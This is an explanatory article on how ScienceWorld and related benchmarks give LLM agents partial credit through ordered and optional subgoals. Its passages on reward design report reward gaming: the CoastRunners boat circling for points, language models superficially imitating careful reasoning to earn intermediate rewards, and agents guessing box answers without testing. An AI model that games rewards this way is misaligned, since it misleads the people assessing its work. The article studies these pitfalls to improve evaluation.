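# Partial-credit scoring with ordered subgoals in simulated science and search environments for LLM agents

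## What an interactive test environment is and why partial credit is given

An interactive test environment is a computer program in which another program, the agent, has to complete a task by taking actions. The agent is usually a large language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to generate text. It issues a command, reads the result, and repeats this until it finishes the task or runs out of turns. Unlike an exam question that takes one answer, the task involves a series of actions, and each one can affect what the agent can do later.

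Researchers turned to such environments because exam marks were a poor guide to what models could do. By 2020 the best models correctly answered more than 90% of the multiple-choice questions on standard school science exams. *ScienceWorld* (Wang, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) turned the kind of question those models got right, such as what happens to an ice cube on a stove, into a task in a simulated, text-only house. The agent had to find the ice, find something hot and bring the two together.

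Two agents built on an 11-billion-parameter model that had trained on science exam questions averaged 0.08 out of 1 across thirty tasks in ScienceWorld. On the melting task they scored 0.00 and 0.01. The best agent in the study averaged 0.17. It had only 1.5 million parameters and had learned by trial and error inside the simulation. *Evaluating agents for scientific discovery* (2026), from Ai2, which helped to build ScienceWorld, describes the gap as one between "book smarts" and "street smarts".

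For the strongest models, that gap has nearly closed. *TALES* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on ScienceWorld and several other collections of text games, and its ten highest-ranked models average between 90 and 96 out of 100 on ScienceWorld. The models in *TALES* get only a short general instruction, while three of the five agents that Wang and colleagues trained relied on a list of currently valid commands.

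All of these figures are averages of partial marks, so an agent could average 0.08 without finishing a single experiment. This makes the figures easy to misread. For example, Ai2 writes that the exam-passing models "failed more than 90% of ScienceWorld", which sounds like a count of failed experiments.

### One task, turn by turn

In one ScienceWorld task, the agent must find out whether a metal fork conducts electricity, then put the fork in a blue box if it does and a green box if it doesn't. The agent starts somewhere in the house and goes to the kitchen, where it issues the command "focus on metal fork" to declare the object it will work on, and the simulator confirms this. It picks up the fork, and the simulator reports that the fork is in its inventory. The agent then walks to the workshop and wires the fork into a circuit with a battery and a red light bulb, one connection per turn.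 It examines the bulb and reads that it is on. Finally, it moves the fork to the blue box, which completes the task. The running score rises through 0.5 and 0.7 to 1.0 along the way.

Each command is an action, and each piece of text that comes back is an observation. An episode is the whole attempt, from the starting state to the end. Wang and colleagues ended an episode when the agent succeeded, failed permanently, or reached the step limit of 100 steps.

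An agent's score can depend heavily on the step limit. Cui and colleagues chose 100 steps for their whole suite because that leaves room for mistakes and recovery without letting an agent acting at random succeed by chance. In their results on Jericho, a set of 54 text adventures written by and for people, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 24.9 out of 100 after 100 steps and 66.9 after 500, so a score means little unless you know the step limit.

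Researchers usually describe this set-up as a partially observable Markov decision process. In words: the world is in some state, the agent sees only part of that state, each action moves the world to a new state and may earn a reward, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action, however the world got there. Wang and colleagues write the process, and the agent's aim, like this:

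$$\langle S, T, A, R, O, \Omega, \gamma \rangle, \qquad \text{maximise } \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

$S$ is the set of all possible states of the world, including details such as the temperature of an object in a closed fridge. $A$ is the set of commands. $T$ gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the command. $R$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ at step $t$. $O$ is the set of texts the agent might read, and $\Omega$ links each state to the texts it can produce. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a point earned 100 steps from now is worth about 0.37 of a point now. $\mathbb{E}$ is the expected value, the average over all possible outcomes weighted by their probability.

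The contents of a closed cupboard are part of the state, but the agent can't observe them until it opens the door. An agent therefore can't choose its next action well from the latest observation alone. In *AgentBoard*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024) let the choice depend on the goal and on a memory of earlier observations and actions. Their version of the process includes a goal but no reward. Designers add scoring to the simulated physics, so another team can score the same world differently. Ma and colleagues did this with ScienceWorld, replacing its score with a measure they call the progress rate.

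### Laboratories and libraries

Simulated laboratories are text worlds that model some physics, chemistry or biology. ScienceWorld covers elementary-school experiments such as boiling water and growing plants. Jansen, Côté and colleagues (2024) built a harder one, *DiscoveryWorld*, set on a fictional Planet X, where the agent has to come up with its own hypotheses and design experiments to test them. They chose simulation because real experiments are expensive and often infeasible. Simulation also makes scoring easier, because the program holds the complete state of the world and can check a result directly. An agent may melt ice on a stove, over a campfire or by leaving it on the kitchen counter, and in each case the program checks whether the ice is now liquid.

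In search question answering, the environment is a collection of documents. At each turn the agent either sends a query to a retriever, a program that returns the passages that best match it, or commits to an answer. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) allows four actions per question and returns three Wikipedia passages per query. One of its questions asks for the birthplace of the singer behind a women's fragrance called Curious. A model without search guessed Beyoncé and answered Houston. The model with search looked up the fragrance and found Britney Spears, looked up her birthplace and found McComb, Mississippi, ran one more search to check, and answered correctly. The question requires two facts, each called a "hop". Searching changes what the agent has read but not the documents, so a program has no physical change, such as melted ice, to inspect along the way. It is easy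 to compare the final answer with a key, but much harder to judge the steps that led to it.

### All or nothing, or marks for part of the task

The simplest score for an agent is its success rate, the share of episodes in which it completes the whole task within the step limit.

Suppose two agents each attempt ten chocolate-melting tasks with five steps: find the chocolate, put it in a pot, put the pot on the stove, turn on the stove, and heat the chocolate until it is liquid. The first agent completes four steps every time and then runs out of turns, while the second completes none, so both have a success rate of 0%.

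Partial credit means awarding marks for completing part of a task. *Beyond pass@1* (2026), a proposal for measuring agents on long tasks, gives a common form in which each subtask has a weight, the weights add up to 1, and the score is the sum of the weights of the subtasks the agent completed. With five equal weights of 0.2, an agent that completes four subtasks scores 0.8 and one that completes none scores 0.

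Designers disagree about how to add up partial credit, and the choice can change the score substantially. The first agent's steps can be grouped into two checkpoints, preparation (the first three steps) and melting (the last two). *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), a benchmark for web-browsing agents, has a strict measure that counts only complete checkpoints, which gives 1 out of 2, or 0.5. Its looser measure averages the fraction done within each checkpoint, which gives (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75. Under the rule of an earlier benchmark, Mind2Web 2, a zero on any critical item makes the whole score zero, so the agent scores 0 if liquid chocolate is critical. *PPT-Eval* (2026), which tests agents on editing PowerPoint slides, dropped that rule because it often failed to reward real progress. The same run can therefore score 0, 0.5, 0.75 or 0.8, depending on the method.

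Designers also have to decide whether an agent can lose credit. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) recomputes the share of verified subgoals after every step, so the score drops when the agent undoes one. Ma and colleagues keep the highest score so far. If chocolate melted and then set again, the agent would lose credit for melting it under the first method and keep it under the second.

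An agent can have a higher partial score than another agent but a lower success rate. Suppose a third agent finishes three of the ten chocolate tasks and makes no progress on the other seven. It averages 0.3, far below the 0.8 of an agent that never melted anything. Ma and colleagues found this reversal in practice. CodeLlama-34b had higher average progress than the smaller CodeLlama-13b (30.0% to 25.8%) but a lower success rate (7.6% to 10.0%). They attribute this partly to the larger model often failing to issue the closing "finish" command in tasks that involve tools. How much that omission matters depends on what you want the agent for.

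### Two reasons that can conflict

One reason to give partial credit is that it can distinguish agents when nearly all of them fail and their success rates are close to zero. Ma and colleagues measured success rates of 2.1% for Llama2-13b and 3.9% for Mistral-7b, but average progress of 18.9% and 24.6%. The same happens with much stronger models on harder tasks. On Jericho, Cui and colleagues found that models with extended reasoning completed 3.6% of their runs and models without it 0.4%, while their average scores were 16.2 and 10.0.

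Partial credit also helps with training. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries things, and the training procedure makes whatever earned a reward more likely next time. If the only reward comes at the very end, an untrained agent may never earn one. Wang and colleagues tested a baseline that chose randomly from the valid commands, and it scored 0.00 on all four change-of-state tasks even with partial credit. An agent that started at that level and earned reward only for melting the ice would have almost nothing to learn from. To make rewards less sparse, Wang and colleagues added 2 to 15 optional subgoals to each task, such as turning on the stove or warming the substance by 10°C. *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (2026) applies the same idea to agents that operate phones, matching each run against a list of milestones to guide training.

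Partial credit is risky because training pushes an agent toward whatever earns points. The standard example is CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions*, players earn points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect finishing the race, but the trained agent scored by going in circles and hitting the same targets over and over. DeepMind (2020) uses the case to show how rewards along the way can change which behaviour is best.

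*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) describes a class of extra rewards that give an agent no reason to go in circles collecting them. Each state has a number, called its potential, and the agent's extra reward for moving between states is the change in potential, with the discount applied. Ignoring the discount, an agent that returns to its starting state earns no extra reward overall. The best behaviour with the extra rewards is also the best behaviour without them. The paper also shows how to build potentials from subgoals.

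Rewarding each subgoal only once would also stop the boat from circling, but it leaves another problem. Suppose the chocolate agent can choose between a cautious routine that always scores 0.8 and never melts anything, and a bold one that gets full marks half the time and 0.2 otherwise. The bold routine averages 0.6, so training on partial credit favours the cautious routine, even though training on success would favour the bold one. The 0.8 is a fair measure of how far the cautious agent got, but a bad training target.

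Language models can also learn to collect intermediate rewards without doing the task. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, warns that frequent rewards can teach a model to imitate careful reasoning superficially, for instance by inserting transition words. In *OpenReward*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) train a model that uses search tools to judge which of two long answers is better, and they reward its choice of tools only when its final judgement is correct. This guards against rewarding empty steps, but it also gives a run with flawless tool use and a wrong verdict the same zero as a run that did nothing, which is the problem partial credit was supposed to solve.

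Jin and colleagues rewarded their model only for an exactly correct final answer. The 7-billion-parameter model still averaged 0.431 across seven question-answering datasets, compared with 0.304 for a model of the same size that used ordinary retrieval without this training. Frequent feedback is apparently not always necessary, at least when an episode lasts four actions rather than a hundred.

### Steps that come too early

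The schemes above give credit for each step an agent completes, regardless of order. But most tasks have a natural order, and an agent can meet a later subgoal before an earlier one.

Departing from the order of subgoals is sometimes harmless. An agent that turns on the stove before it fetches the chocolate has preheated the stove, and deducting points for that seems petty. But in the fork task, an agent that puts the fork in the blue box without building a circuit has reached the right answer without testing anything, and it had a one-in-two chance of guessing correctly.

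Test environments differ in how strictly they enforce the order of actions. Cui and colleagues include a small game called Simon Says in which the agent must repeat commands in a set order, and a single command out of order restarts the game. *OptionWorld* (2026), a test for long-term personal assistants, lets the agent act in any order but credits a judgement as grounded only if the agent had already obtained the evidence for it.

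In a search task, if a model learned in training that Britney Spears launched the fragrance Curious, it can search for her birthplace without looking up the fragrance. A scorer with a fixed list of two hops then has to count the first hop as either skipped or unnecessary for that agent.

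## How ScienceWorld simulates a school laboratory

ScienceWorld takes place in a house with ten locations: a kitchen, bathroom, bedroom, living room, workshop, art studio, foundry, greenhouse, hallway and the area outside. The map never changes, but the program varies the rooms' contents each time it starts, so the living room might have a bookcase with three books in one episode and no bookcase in the next. Wang and colleagues did this to discourage agents from memorising the house.

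The house holds up to 195 types of object, including 23 animals, 11 plants, 25 substances, 13 electrical components and 16 devices such as a stove, a thermometer and a stopwatch. The simulator stores them in a tree, with each object inside another. For example, an orange may be in a bowl, which is on a counter in the kitchen. Each object is also made of one of about 80 materials, such as glass, iron or wood, and its material determines how it behaves when an agent heats it or wires it into a circuit.

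### From typed text to one action

There are 25 kinds of action. Many are familiar from text adventures: open a door, pick up an object, read a book, eat something, flush the toilet. Others belong to the laboratory, such as connecting two electrical parts, mixing the contents of a container or using a thermometer on a substance. Five of the 25 take two objects, 16 take one, and four take none. With about 200 objects to choose from, that gives

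$$5 \times 200^2 + 16 \times 200 + 4 \approx 200{,}000$$

possible commands at each step. Nearly all of them come from the five two-object actions, and only a small fraction make any sense.

The agent types ordinary text, and a parser has to turn it into exactly one action. Each action is a template with slots for objects, and a template can have several wordings, so "go to kitchen" and "move to kitchen" mean the same thing. The parser collects every name for each object the agent can currently see. Frozen water, for instance, can be called "ice", "solid water" or "substance". If the text matches one valid action, the simulator carries it out. If it matches several, as "take apple" does when one apple is on the table and another is in a bowl, the agent picks from a numbered list. If it matches none, the agent gets an error message.

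The parser accepts valid commands even when they aren't sensible. In a log from *Knowledge-enhanced Agents for Interactive Text Games* (2023), an agent types "pour red light bulb into hallway". The simulator reports that the agent has poured the bulb into the hallway, and the bulb disappears from the workshop table.

After each command, the agent can read the command's immediate effect, a description of the room, and a list of what it is carrying. *A Song of Ice and Fire* (Teodorescu, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) treats these as separate text channels. In the paper's example, an agent fetches water by moving a glass cup to the sink and turning the sink on. When it looks in the sink, it reads that the cup contains "a substance called water".

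### Heat

Most text games change only when the player does something. Wang and colleagues wrote their own simulator because they wanted processes that continue without the player. Heat is the clearest example, since a pot on a hot stove keeps getting hotter while the agent is in another room. An agent can also let time pass. The instructions in *From Novice to Expert* (2024), which trains language models on ScienceWorld, list a "wait" command that lasts ten steps and a "wait1" command that lasts one.

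When an agent turns on a stove with a metal pot of ice on it, the stove heats the pot. The simulator treats everything inside the same container as touching, so heat can also pass between the pot's contents. At every step, some heat moves from the hotter object to the cooler one. The share that moves depends on how well the objects conduct heat, so a metal pot warms its contents faster than a ceramic one. When the temperature of the ice passes the melting point of water, the simulator changes its state from solid to liquid. At the boiling point, it changes the state from liquid to gas.

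Fridges and freezers draw heat out of objects. Rooms exchange heat with their contents, so ice left on a counter melts without a stove. Flammable materials also have a combustion point, and an object heated past it catches fire and eventually turns to ash unless the agent puts it out. A hot object shut in a wooden cupboard may set the cupboard on fire and warm the rest of the kitchen.

The steps before heating or cooling are flexible too. Teodorescu and colleagues mapped the steps that lead to ice and steam in the kitchen and found that some weren't strictly necessary. For example, an agent can collect water by putting a container under the tap, or just by closing the drain and letting the sink fill.

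### Electricity

Every electrical part has exactly two terminals, where it can connect to other objects. Parts with a direction, such as batteries and light bulbs, have an anode and a cathode, while wires have terminals 1 and 2. The agent connects one pair of terminals at a time with commands such as "connect battery anode to blue wire terminal 1". A device works when it is in a closed loop with a power source and every other object in the loop conducts. The simulator models only this kind of circuit, called a series circuit. Some power sources work only under certain conditions. For example, a solar panel produces no power indoors.

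Wang and colleagues also gave every non-electrical object a pair of terminals, so an agent can wire a fork into a circuit with a light bulb. The bulb lights if the fork is metal and stays off if it's plastic. The agent can test the conductivity of any object in the house this way.

ScienceWorld also allows a lot of useless wiring. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried alternatives to the correct next command to teach a model what each would do. In one conductivity task, the simulator let them connect a light bulb to a freezer and the agent's inventory to an orange wire.

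### Chemistry, living things and motion

The chemistry engine is a list of known reactions. When an agent mixes the right substances in a container, the simulator replaces them with the product. For example, salt and water become salt water, and two colours of paint become a third. The list also includes rust and some reactions between foods.

Plants and animals move through life stages. A plant goes from seed to seedling to juvenile to adult to reproducing plant, and it advances only while it has what it needs, such as soil and water. It dies if the agent does not water it, pulls it out of the soil or lets it get too hot. Bees usually carry pollen between flowers, and pollinated flowers wilt and become fruits with seeds inside.

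Those seeds inherit genes. For some plants, each parent carries two versions of a gene, and the simulator combines them with a Punnett square, a grid that lists the possible pairings. If the agent crosses a plant that has two dominant versions with one that has two recessive versions, all the offspring carry one of each and show the dominant trait. If the agent then crosses those offspring with each other, about a quarter of the next generation shows the recessive trait. An agent can learn which trait is dominant by growing two generations and counting flowers, as Gregor Mendel did with peas.

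Forces were the hardest part of the curriculum to represent in text because most force experiments need two or three dimensions. Wang and colleagues kept one force experiment, in which a block slides down a ramp. The block's speed depends on the ramp's angle and surface friction, and the agent reads how far down the block has slid, for example 60% of the way. The agent can compare two ramps by counting steps or using a stopwatch.

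ScienceWorld simplifies its science to the level of an elementary school lesson. The heat equation is rough, living things change in discrete steps, and circuits have no resistance, so the simulator can't represent a poor conductor that leaves a bulb dim. The simulated house is also safer than a real one, since an agent can't burn itself on a campfire. Wang and colleagues warn against treating an agent's actions as a demonstration of safe procedure.

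### Thirty tasks and 7,200 variations

Wang and colleagues chose ten topics from a published list of 400 in science exams, selecting ones that would work in text and didn't depend on fine spatial reasoning. Each topic has two to four tasks, for thirty in all. Each task has many variations, which change the substance or organism, the agent's starting place and the contents of the rooms. Some variations also remove the obvious tool or material, so an agent may have to find another source of heat because the stove is broken, or dig up soil outside with a shovel because there is none indoors.

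The numbers of variations in the table come from the project's README, as reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. The last column gives the average number of actions in a worked solution for each task, as reported in *SwiftSage* (Lin, Fu and colleagues, 2023).

| Topic | Tasks | Variations | Actions in a worked solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes of state | Boil, melt, freeze, or any change | 120 | 75–108 |
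| Measurement | Use a thermometer; find the melting point of a known or an unknown substance | 1,276 | 21–65 |
| Electrical circuits | Power a device; power it from a renewable or non-renewable source; test a known or an unknown material | 1,540 | 14–29 |
| Classification | Find a living thing, a non-living thing, a plant or an animal | 1,200 | 9–15 |
| Growing plants | Grow a plant; grow a fruit | 252 | 70–80 |
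| Chemistry | Follow a recipe; mix secondary or tertiary paint colours | 104 | 15–34 |
| Life spans | Pick the longest-lived animal, the shortest-lived, or one and then the other | 375 | 7–8 |
| Life stages | Identify the stages of a plant or an animal in order | 24 | 16–40 |
| Forces | Compare the angles of two ramps; compare friction on known or unknown surfaces | 1,716 | 85–123 |
| Genetics | Find the dominant trait in peas or in an invented plant | 600 | 130–132 |

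ScienceWorld's thirty tasks have 7,207 variations in total, but the number per task varies widely. For example, the friction task with known surfaces has 1,386, while the animal life-stage task has ten. Eleven tasks have 36 or fewer, so Ai2's statement that each task has hundreds of randomised configurations is true of only some of them.

Half of each task's variations are for training, a quarter for development and a quarter for the final test. Wang and colleagues split them so that some substances, animals and plants appear only in the development and test sets. Lin and colleagues give the example of an agent that practises by boiling water and then has to boil tin. Memorising where the water is won't help it boil tin, but learning to find a substance, heat it and watch its state might.

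Wang and colleagues wrote thirty oracle programs, one for each task, to provide examples for agents that learn by imitation. Each oracle solves every variation of its task but uses only one standard method, such as the stove for boiling, which limits what agents can learn from it. Lin and colleagues trained a small model on oracle solutions and found that it tended to repeat pointless actions when something went wrong, such as when the stove was broken. The solutions contain only correct actions, so the model had no examples of recovering from a mistake.

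The oracle solutions are not always the shortest, although Zhang and colleagues describe them as optimal. On long tasks, Lin and colleagues' agent often earned points faster than the oracle. Solution length matters because Wang and colleagues stopped their agents at 100 steps. The oracle averages 108 actions to boil a substance, 123 to compare friction on unknown surfaces and at least 130 for each of the two genetics tasks, so an agent that copied it perfectly would usually have run out of steps on these four tasks.

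### Declaring an intention

Wang and colleagues included the focus action, the "focus on" command from the metal-fork task, because they wanted an agent to accomplish a task intentionally. If the simulator checked only for melted ice, an agent could succeed by accident, for instance by taking an ice cube from the freezer and leaving it out. In a boiling task, the agent has to focus on the water before boiling it.

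The agent also uses the focus command to give answers. A set of ScienceWorld tasks on Hugging Face includes the instruction "Focus on the animal with the longest life span", and in one variation the agent answers by focusing on a giant tortoise egg. In the life-stage tasks, the agent focuses on each stage in turn, from the earliest to the latest. In the melting-point tasks, it focuses on one of two answer boxes.

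The focus action makes an agent's intention easy to check, but no student in a real laboratory does anything like it. Lin and colleagues note that a single wrong focus can end the run, and they barred their small model from using the command until a larger model had stepped in to plan. Some versions of the task text include a warning not to focus on objects that aren't central to the task. An agent can therefore know how to do an experiment and still fail because it used "focus" to mean "look closely at".

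### Two boxes and an unknown substance

Some tasks require a change in the world, such as a grown fruit, which the simulator can check directly. Others require a conclusion, which is harder to check if the agent writes it in its own words. Wang and colleagues turned these into forced choices, such as the two boxes in the metal-fork task. In the melting-point tasks, the agent picks a box according to whether the melting point is above or below a threshold such as 50°C. The box colours don't reveal the answer, because their meanings vary between tasks. Blue means "conducts" in the metal-fork task but "doesn't conduct" in an aluminium-foil task that Zhang and colleagues reproduce.

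With only two boxes to choose from, an agent can pick the right one without an experiment, either by remembering the answer or by guessing. To account for memory, Wang and colleagues paired tasks. One conductivity task uses a familiar object, such as a metal fork. Its partner uses something like "unknown substance B", whose properties the program generates at random, so the agent can't recall them. Tasks on melting points, friction and genetics have similar pairs. An agent that relies on recall should do better on the known version, and the size of the difference suggests how much recall helps. Wang and colleagues didn't see this difference in their own agents, which struggled too much with basics such as finding their way around.

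Two runs in *Policy Improvement using Language Feedback Models* (2024) show why ScienceWorld pairs conductivity tasks on known materials with tasks on unknown ones. In one, the agent enters the workshop with a piece of aluminium foil at step 37 and puts it in the box for conductors at step 38. Foil does conduct, so the answer is right, but the agent never built a circuit to test it. In the other, the agent picks up an unknown substance at step 13 and puts it in the box for conductors at step 15, again without time for a test. It could not have known from memory whether the substance conducts, so it must have guessed.

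Even with pairing, an agent that guesses will be right half the time. On the ten variations of the unknown task that Lin and colleagues used for testing, it has about a 5% chance of picking the right box at least eight times. A few correct boxes are therefore weak evidence that an agent can run the experiment. It's better to check whether the agent built the circuit, which the simulator records.

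### Aids that a tester can switch on

ScienceWorld can also give an agent a list of currently valid commands, so that the agent chooses a command instead of writing one. Wang and colleagues found that agents with the list generally did better. Teodorescu and colleagues counted an average of about 800 commands on the list in the kitchen, rising to around 1,500 as their agent became more capable and made new objects. Many of those commands have no effect.

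ScienceWorld also has five simplifications that a tester can turn on one by one or all at once in an "easy" mode. One adds a teleport command that takes the agent to any room in a single step. Another leaves all containers open, so the agent doesn't have to search cupboards. A third provides self-watering flower pots, which removes one of the main ways to kill a plant.

Each aid removes something that the test would otherwise measure. Wang and colleagues found that agents lacked everyday skills such as getting around the house, and an agent that teleports doesn't need that skill. Such settings are common in later work. The prompt in *From Novice to Expert* tells the model that it can teleport and that all containers are already open. ModelScope's *Source code for trinity.common.workflows.envs.sciworld.sciworld_workflow*, part of a toolkit for training language models, loads every task in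 easy mode. Two agents with the same score may have done tasks of very different difficulty, so it helps to check the settings before comparing them.

### The metal fork, command by command

In the metal-fork task, the blue box is for a conductor and the green box for an insulator. Suppose the agent starts in the hallway, with all the doors open and no aids. It could solve the task with these twelve commands:

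1. go to kitchen
2. focus on metal fork
3. pick up metal fork
4. go to hallway
5. go to workshop
6. connect battery cathode to orange wire terminal 1
7. connect orange wire terminal 2 to anode in red light bulb
8. connect metal fork terminal 1 to cathode in red light bulb
9. connect metal fork terminal 2 to blue wire terminal 1
10. connect battery anode to blue wire terminal 2
11. examine red light bulb
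12. move metal fork to blue answer box

Wang and colleagues print a shortened transcript that leaves out part of the wiring. Commands 7, 9 and 10 fill the gap in the simplest way the rules for terminals allow.

The first five commands fetch the fork and declare it as the object of the experiment. The next five each make one connection in a loop that runs from the battery through the orange wire, the bulb, the fork and the blue wire, and back to the battery. The bulb stays off until the agent makes the last connection. At command 11, the agent observes the bulb and the simulator describes it as on, so the fork must conduct. The last command records that answer and takes the fork out of the circuit.

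The oracle's solutions to this kind of task average about 26 actions, more than twice as many. An agent often also has to open doors or start from a room further away.

With a plastic fork, the first eleven commands would be the same except for the object's name, but the bulb would stay off. This result is harder to interpret than a lit bulb, which shows that the fork conducts because the circuit can't work otherwise. The bulb could be off because the fork is an insulator or because the agent connected something wrongly. A careful experimenter would replace the fork with an ordinary wire. If the bulb then lights, the rest of the wiring was correct and the fork doesn't conduct.

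*SkillScaffold* (2026), which trains agents with the help of written routines, includes one for this experiment. Under this routine, the agent rechecks its connections if the bulb stays dark and assumes nothing about the material. But the routine has no step for an object that doesn't conduct, so an agent that followed it exactly would never put a plastic fork in the green box.

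## How ScienceWorld turns subgoals into a score

ScienceWorld gives the agent a running score from 0 to 1 after every command. Wang and colleagues built that score from two kinds of subgoal, and meeting either kind raises it. Main subgoals are the conditions an agent must meet, by any method, to complete the task. In the melting task, the agent has to focus on the substance and then change it from a solid to a liquid. Optional subgoals, such as turning on the stove, reward progress along one standard route. Later studies often multiply the score by 100 and report it in points.

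Ma and colleagues explain how the marks divide. The main subgoals alone are enough for all 100 points, while an optional subgoal earns very little, for example one point. They print both lists for one task, "freeze orange juice". The main subgoals come in this order:

1. The agent focuses on the juice.
2. The juice is liquid.
3. The juice is solid.

The optional subgoals can come in any order:

- The agent is in the same place as the juice.
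- The juice is alone in one container.
- The juice is in the fridge.
- The juice is in the freezer.
- The juice has cooled by at least 5°C.

ScienceWorld can label a subgoal optional even when the experiment requires it. An agent can't freeze juice without going to where the juice is, and Ma and colleagues object that such a step deserves more than a token point. The fridge step has the opposite problem, because it earns a point even though juice stays liquid in an ordinary fridge.

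An agent that completes the main list gets 100 points regardless of method, so the optional subgoals only affect runs that fall short. Melting ice over a campfire earns the same 100 as melting it on a stove. But if both agents run out of steps just before the ice melts, the agent using the stove has an extra point for turning it on. Finishing faster doesn't raise the score either. In one task that *Knowledge-enhanced Agents for Interactive Text Games* describes, one language model finished in five steps and another in 63, and both got a perfect score.

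### How much a subgoal is worth

Neither Wang and colleagues nor Ma and colleagues give the weight of each main subgoal. Published runs show that the weights vary a lot between tasks, and that an optional step is not always worth one point.

In the metal-fork transcript from Wang and colleagues, the final move into the blue box is worth 0.3. In a log line from *Knowledge-enhanced Agents for Interactive Text Games*, the command "go to outside" earns 16 points. Going outside is hardly a method-neutral goal, so this looks like an optional subgoal worth sixteen times what Ma and colleagues' example suggests.

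The averages in that study also allow a rough estimate of what an unfinished run is worth. One of its agents, Swift, follows the design of Lin and colleagues' small model. On the task of finding a non-living thing and putting it in a box, one version of Swift got a perfect score in 96% of runs and averaged 99.0 points. The other 4% must therefore have averaged about

$$\frac{99.0 - 0.96 \times 100}{0.04} = 75$$

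On an electricity task, another version of Swift finished 40% of its runs and averaged 51.6 points. By the same arithmetic, its unfinished runs averaged about 19 points, compared with 75 on the other task. A single average over thirty tasks combines these scores as if they measured the same thing.

An agent can score well on the non-living-thing task without completing it. Wang and colleagues found that most of their agents that learned by trial and error soon earned most of the points but struggled to pick the object up and move it to the box. Their random baseline averaged 0.63, higher than any of the five trained agents, which scored between 0.17 and 0.56. Nearly everything in a house is non-living, so an agent that focuses on objects at random will usually choose a correct one.

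A team that needs exact weights for a task can measure them by playing the task by hand and recording each jump in the score, which the simulator returns after every command.

### How the ordered list advances

ScienceWorld checks the main subgoals in order, moving to the next only when the agent meets the current one. Ma and colleagues point out that an agent that fails the initial subgoals can therefore only get a very low score, even if those subgoals are far from the starting state.

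The orange-juice list includes subgoals for both liquid and solid juice. Juice can't be both at once, yet an agent can get all 100 points, so the scorer must keep the credit for the liquid subgoal after the juice has frozen.

The scorer must also credit a condition that is already true when its turn comes. Orange juice is normally liquid at the start, so if the scorer required it to *become* liquid, an agent that simply put it in the freezer could never finish the task. Focusing on liquid juice should therefore earn two main subgoals, one for the focus and one for the juice being liquid. The scorer might credit both on the focus command or credit the liquid subgoal one step later, which would matter only if the episode ended on the focus command.

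The free subgoal comes after the focus subgoal and before the solid subgoal. The agent can therefore complete the list only if the juice changes state after the agent has declared its intention, so juice that was already frozen doesn't count.

This can penalize an agent that does the right things in the wrong order. Suppose it freezes the juice before focusing on it. The focus subgoal is met, and the scorer next checks whether the juice is liquid, but it is already solid. To finish, the agent has to thaw the juice and freeze it again, although the worked solutions to such tasks already use most or all of the 100 steps. An early step is harmless if its condition still holds when the scorer checks for it, but freezing the juice early removes the liquid state that the scorer checks for first.

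### Five agents and a carton of orange juice

To put numbers on this, assume that the three main subgoals have equal weights and that each optional subgoal is worth one point, as in Ma and colleagues' example. Let $m$ be the number of main subgoals the agent has met in order and $u$ the number of optional ones. Then

$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} 100 & \text{if } m = 3 \\ \dfrac{100}{3}\,m + u & \text{if } m < 3 \end{cases}$$

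The equal weights are an assumption, and the real weights may well differ.

The first agent goes to the kitchen, opens the fridge, focuses on the juice and then does nothing until the step limit. It gets 66.7 points for meeting the focus and liquid subgoals, and one more for being in the same place as the juice. It may get another two if the juice started in the fridge in its own container and the scorer credits arrangements that the agent didn't make. Its total is between 68 and 70.

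The second agent never focuses. It puts the juice in the fridge, moves it to the freezer and waits until it is solid. The agent completes all five optional subgoals but no main subgoal, so it gets 5 points.

A third agent also freezes the juice and then focuses on it. The fourth focuses first and puts the juice in the freezer, but runs out of steps while the juice is still liquid. The fifth takes the same actions as the fourth, but the juice freezes before the steps run out.

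| Agent | Main subgoals met | Optional subgoals met | Is the juice frozen? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focuses, then stops | 2 | 1 to 3 | No | 68–70 |
| Freezes the juice, never focuses | 0 | 5 | Yes | 5 |
| Freezes the juice, then focuses | 1 | 5 | Yes | 38 |
| Focuses, runs out of time with the juice in the freezer | 2 | 5 | No | 72 |
| Focuses, then freezes the juice | 3 | Any | Yes | 100 |

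The two agents that produced frozen juice out of order score lower than the two that produced none. The agent that did nothing after its focus command scores within four points of the agent that needed only a short wait to finish.

Different weights would change the scores but not necessarily their ranking. If the focus and liquid subgoals were worth 10 points each and the solid subgoal 80, the five scores would be about 22, 5, 15, 25 and 100, and their ranking would stay the same.

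On the freezing task, Wang and colleagues report average scores of 0.00 to 0.04 for their agents, or 0 to 4 points. These scores fall at the bottom of this table, below the 5 points an agent can earn without ever focusing.

The freezing task has thirty variations, about a quarter of them for testing, and the two 11-billion-parameter models each made one attempt at every test variation. The better model averaged 0.01, which is no more than about 12 points in total over seven or eight attempts. If a correct focus is worth even 15 points, this model either never focused on the right substance or lost the credit by failing afterwards. Its low score therefore mostly reflects a failure to start the task properly, and is no evidence about whether it had the knowledge needed to freeze something.

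### What a wrong step costs

ScienceWorld doesn't penalize invalid commands or count them as steps. Wang and colleagues had to add a rule that restarted training for two of their agents after 100 invalid commands, because those agents could otherwise have stayed stuck indefinitely.

The scorer gives no credit for an out-of-order step. An agent that freezes the juice without focusing on it first loses no points, but it gains none for the solid subgoal. It can still recover if it has enough steps left.

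Focusing on the wrong object can be a much more serious mistake because, as Lin and colleagues warn, it can end the episode, even if the agent is only on its fifth command and has a good plan.

The first focus needs to be final in tasks where the focus action is the answer. In one of the life-span tasks, the agent has to find three animals and focus on the one that lives longest. If wrong answers had no penalty, the agent could focus on all three in turn and always succeed. When the first focus is final, a guess is right a third of the time. If the agent has to pick the longest-lived animal and then the shortest-lived, a guess is right one time in six.

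That justification doesn't apply to the freezing task. An agent that focuses on the freezer to see what's in it isn't guessing, and it couldn't find out how to freeze juice by focusing on every object in the kitchen.

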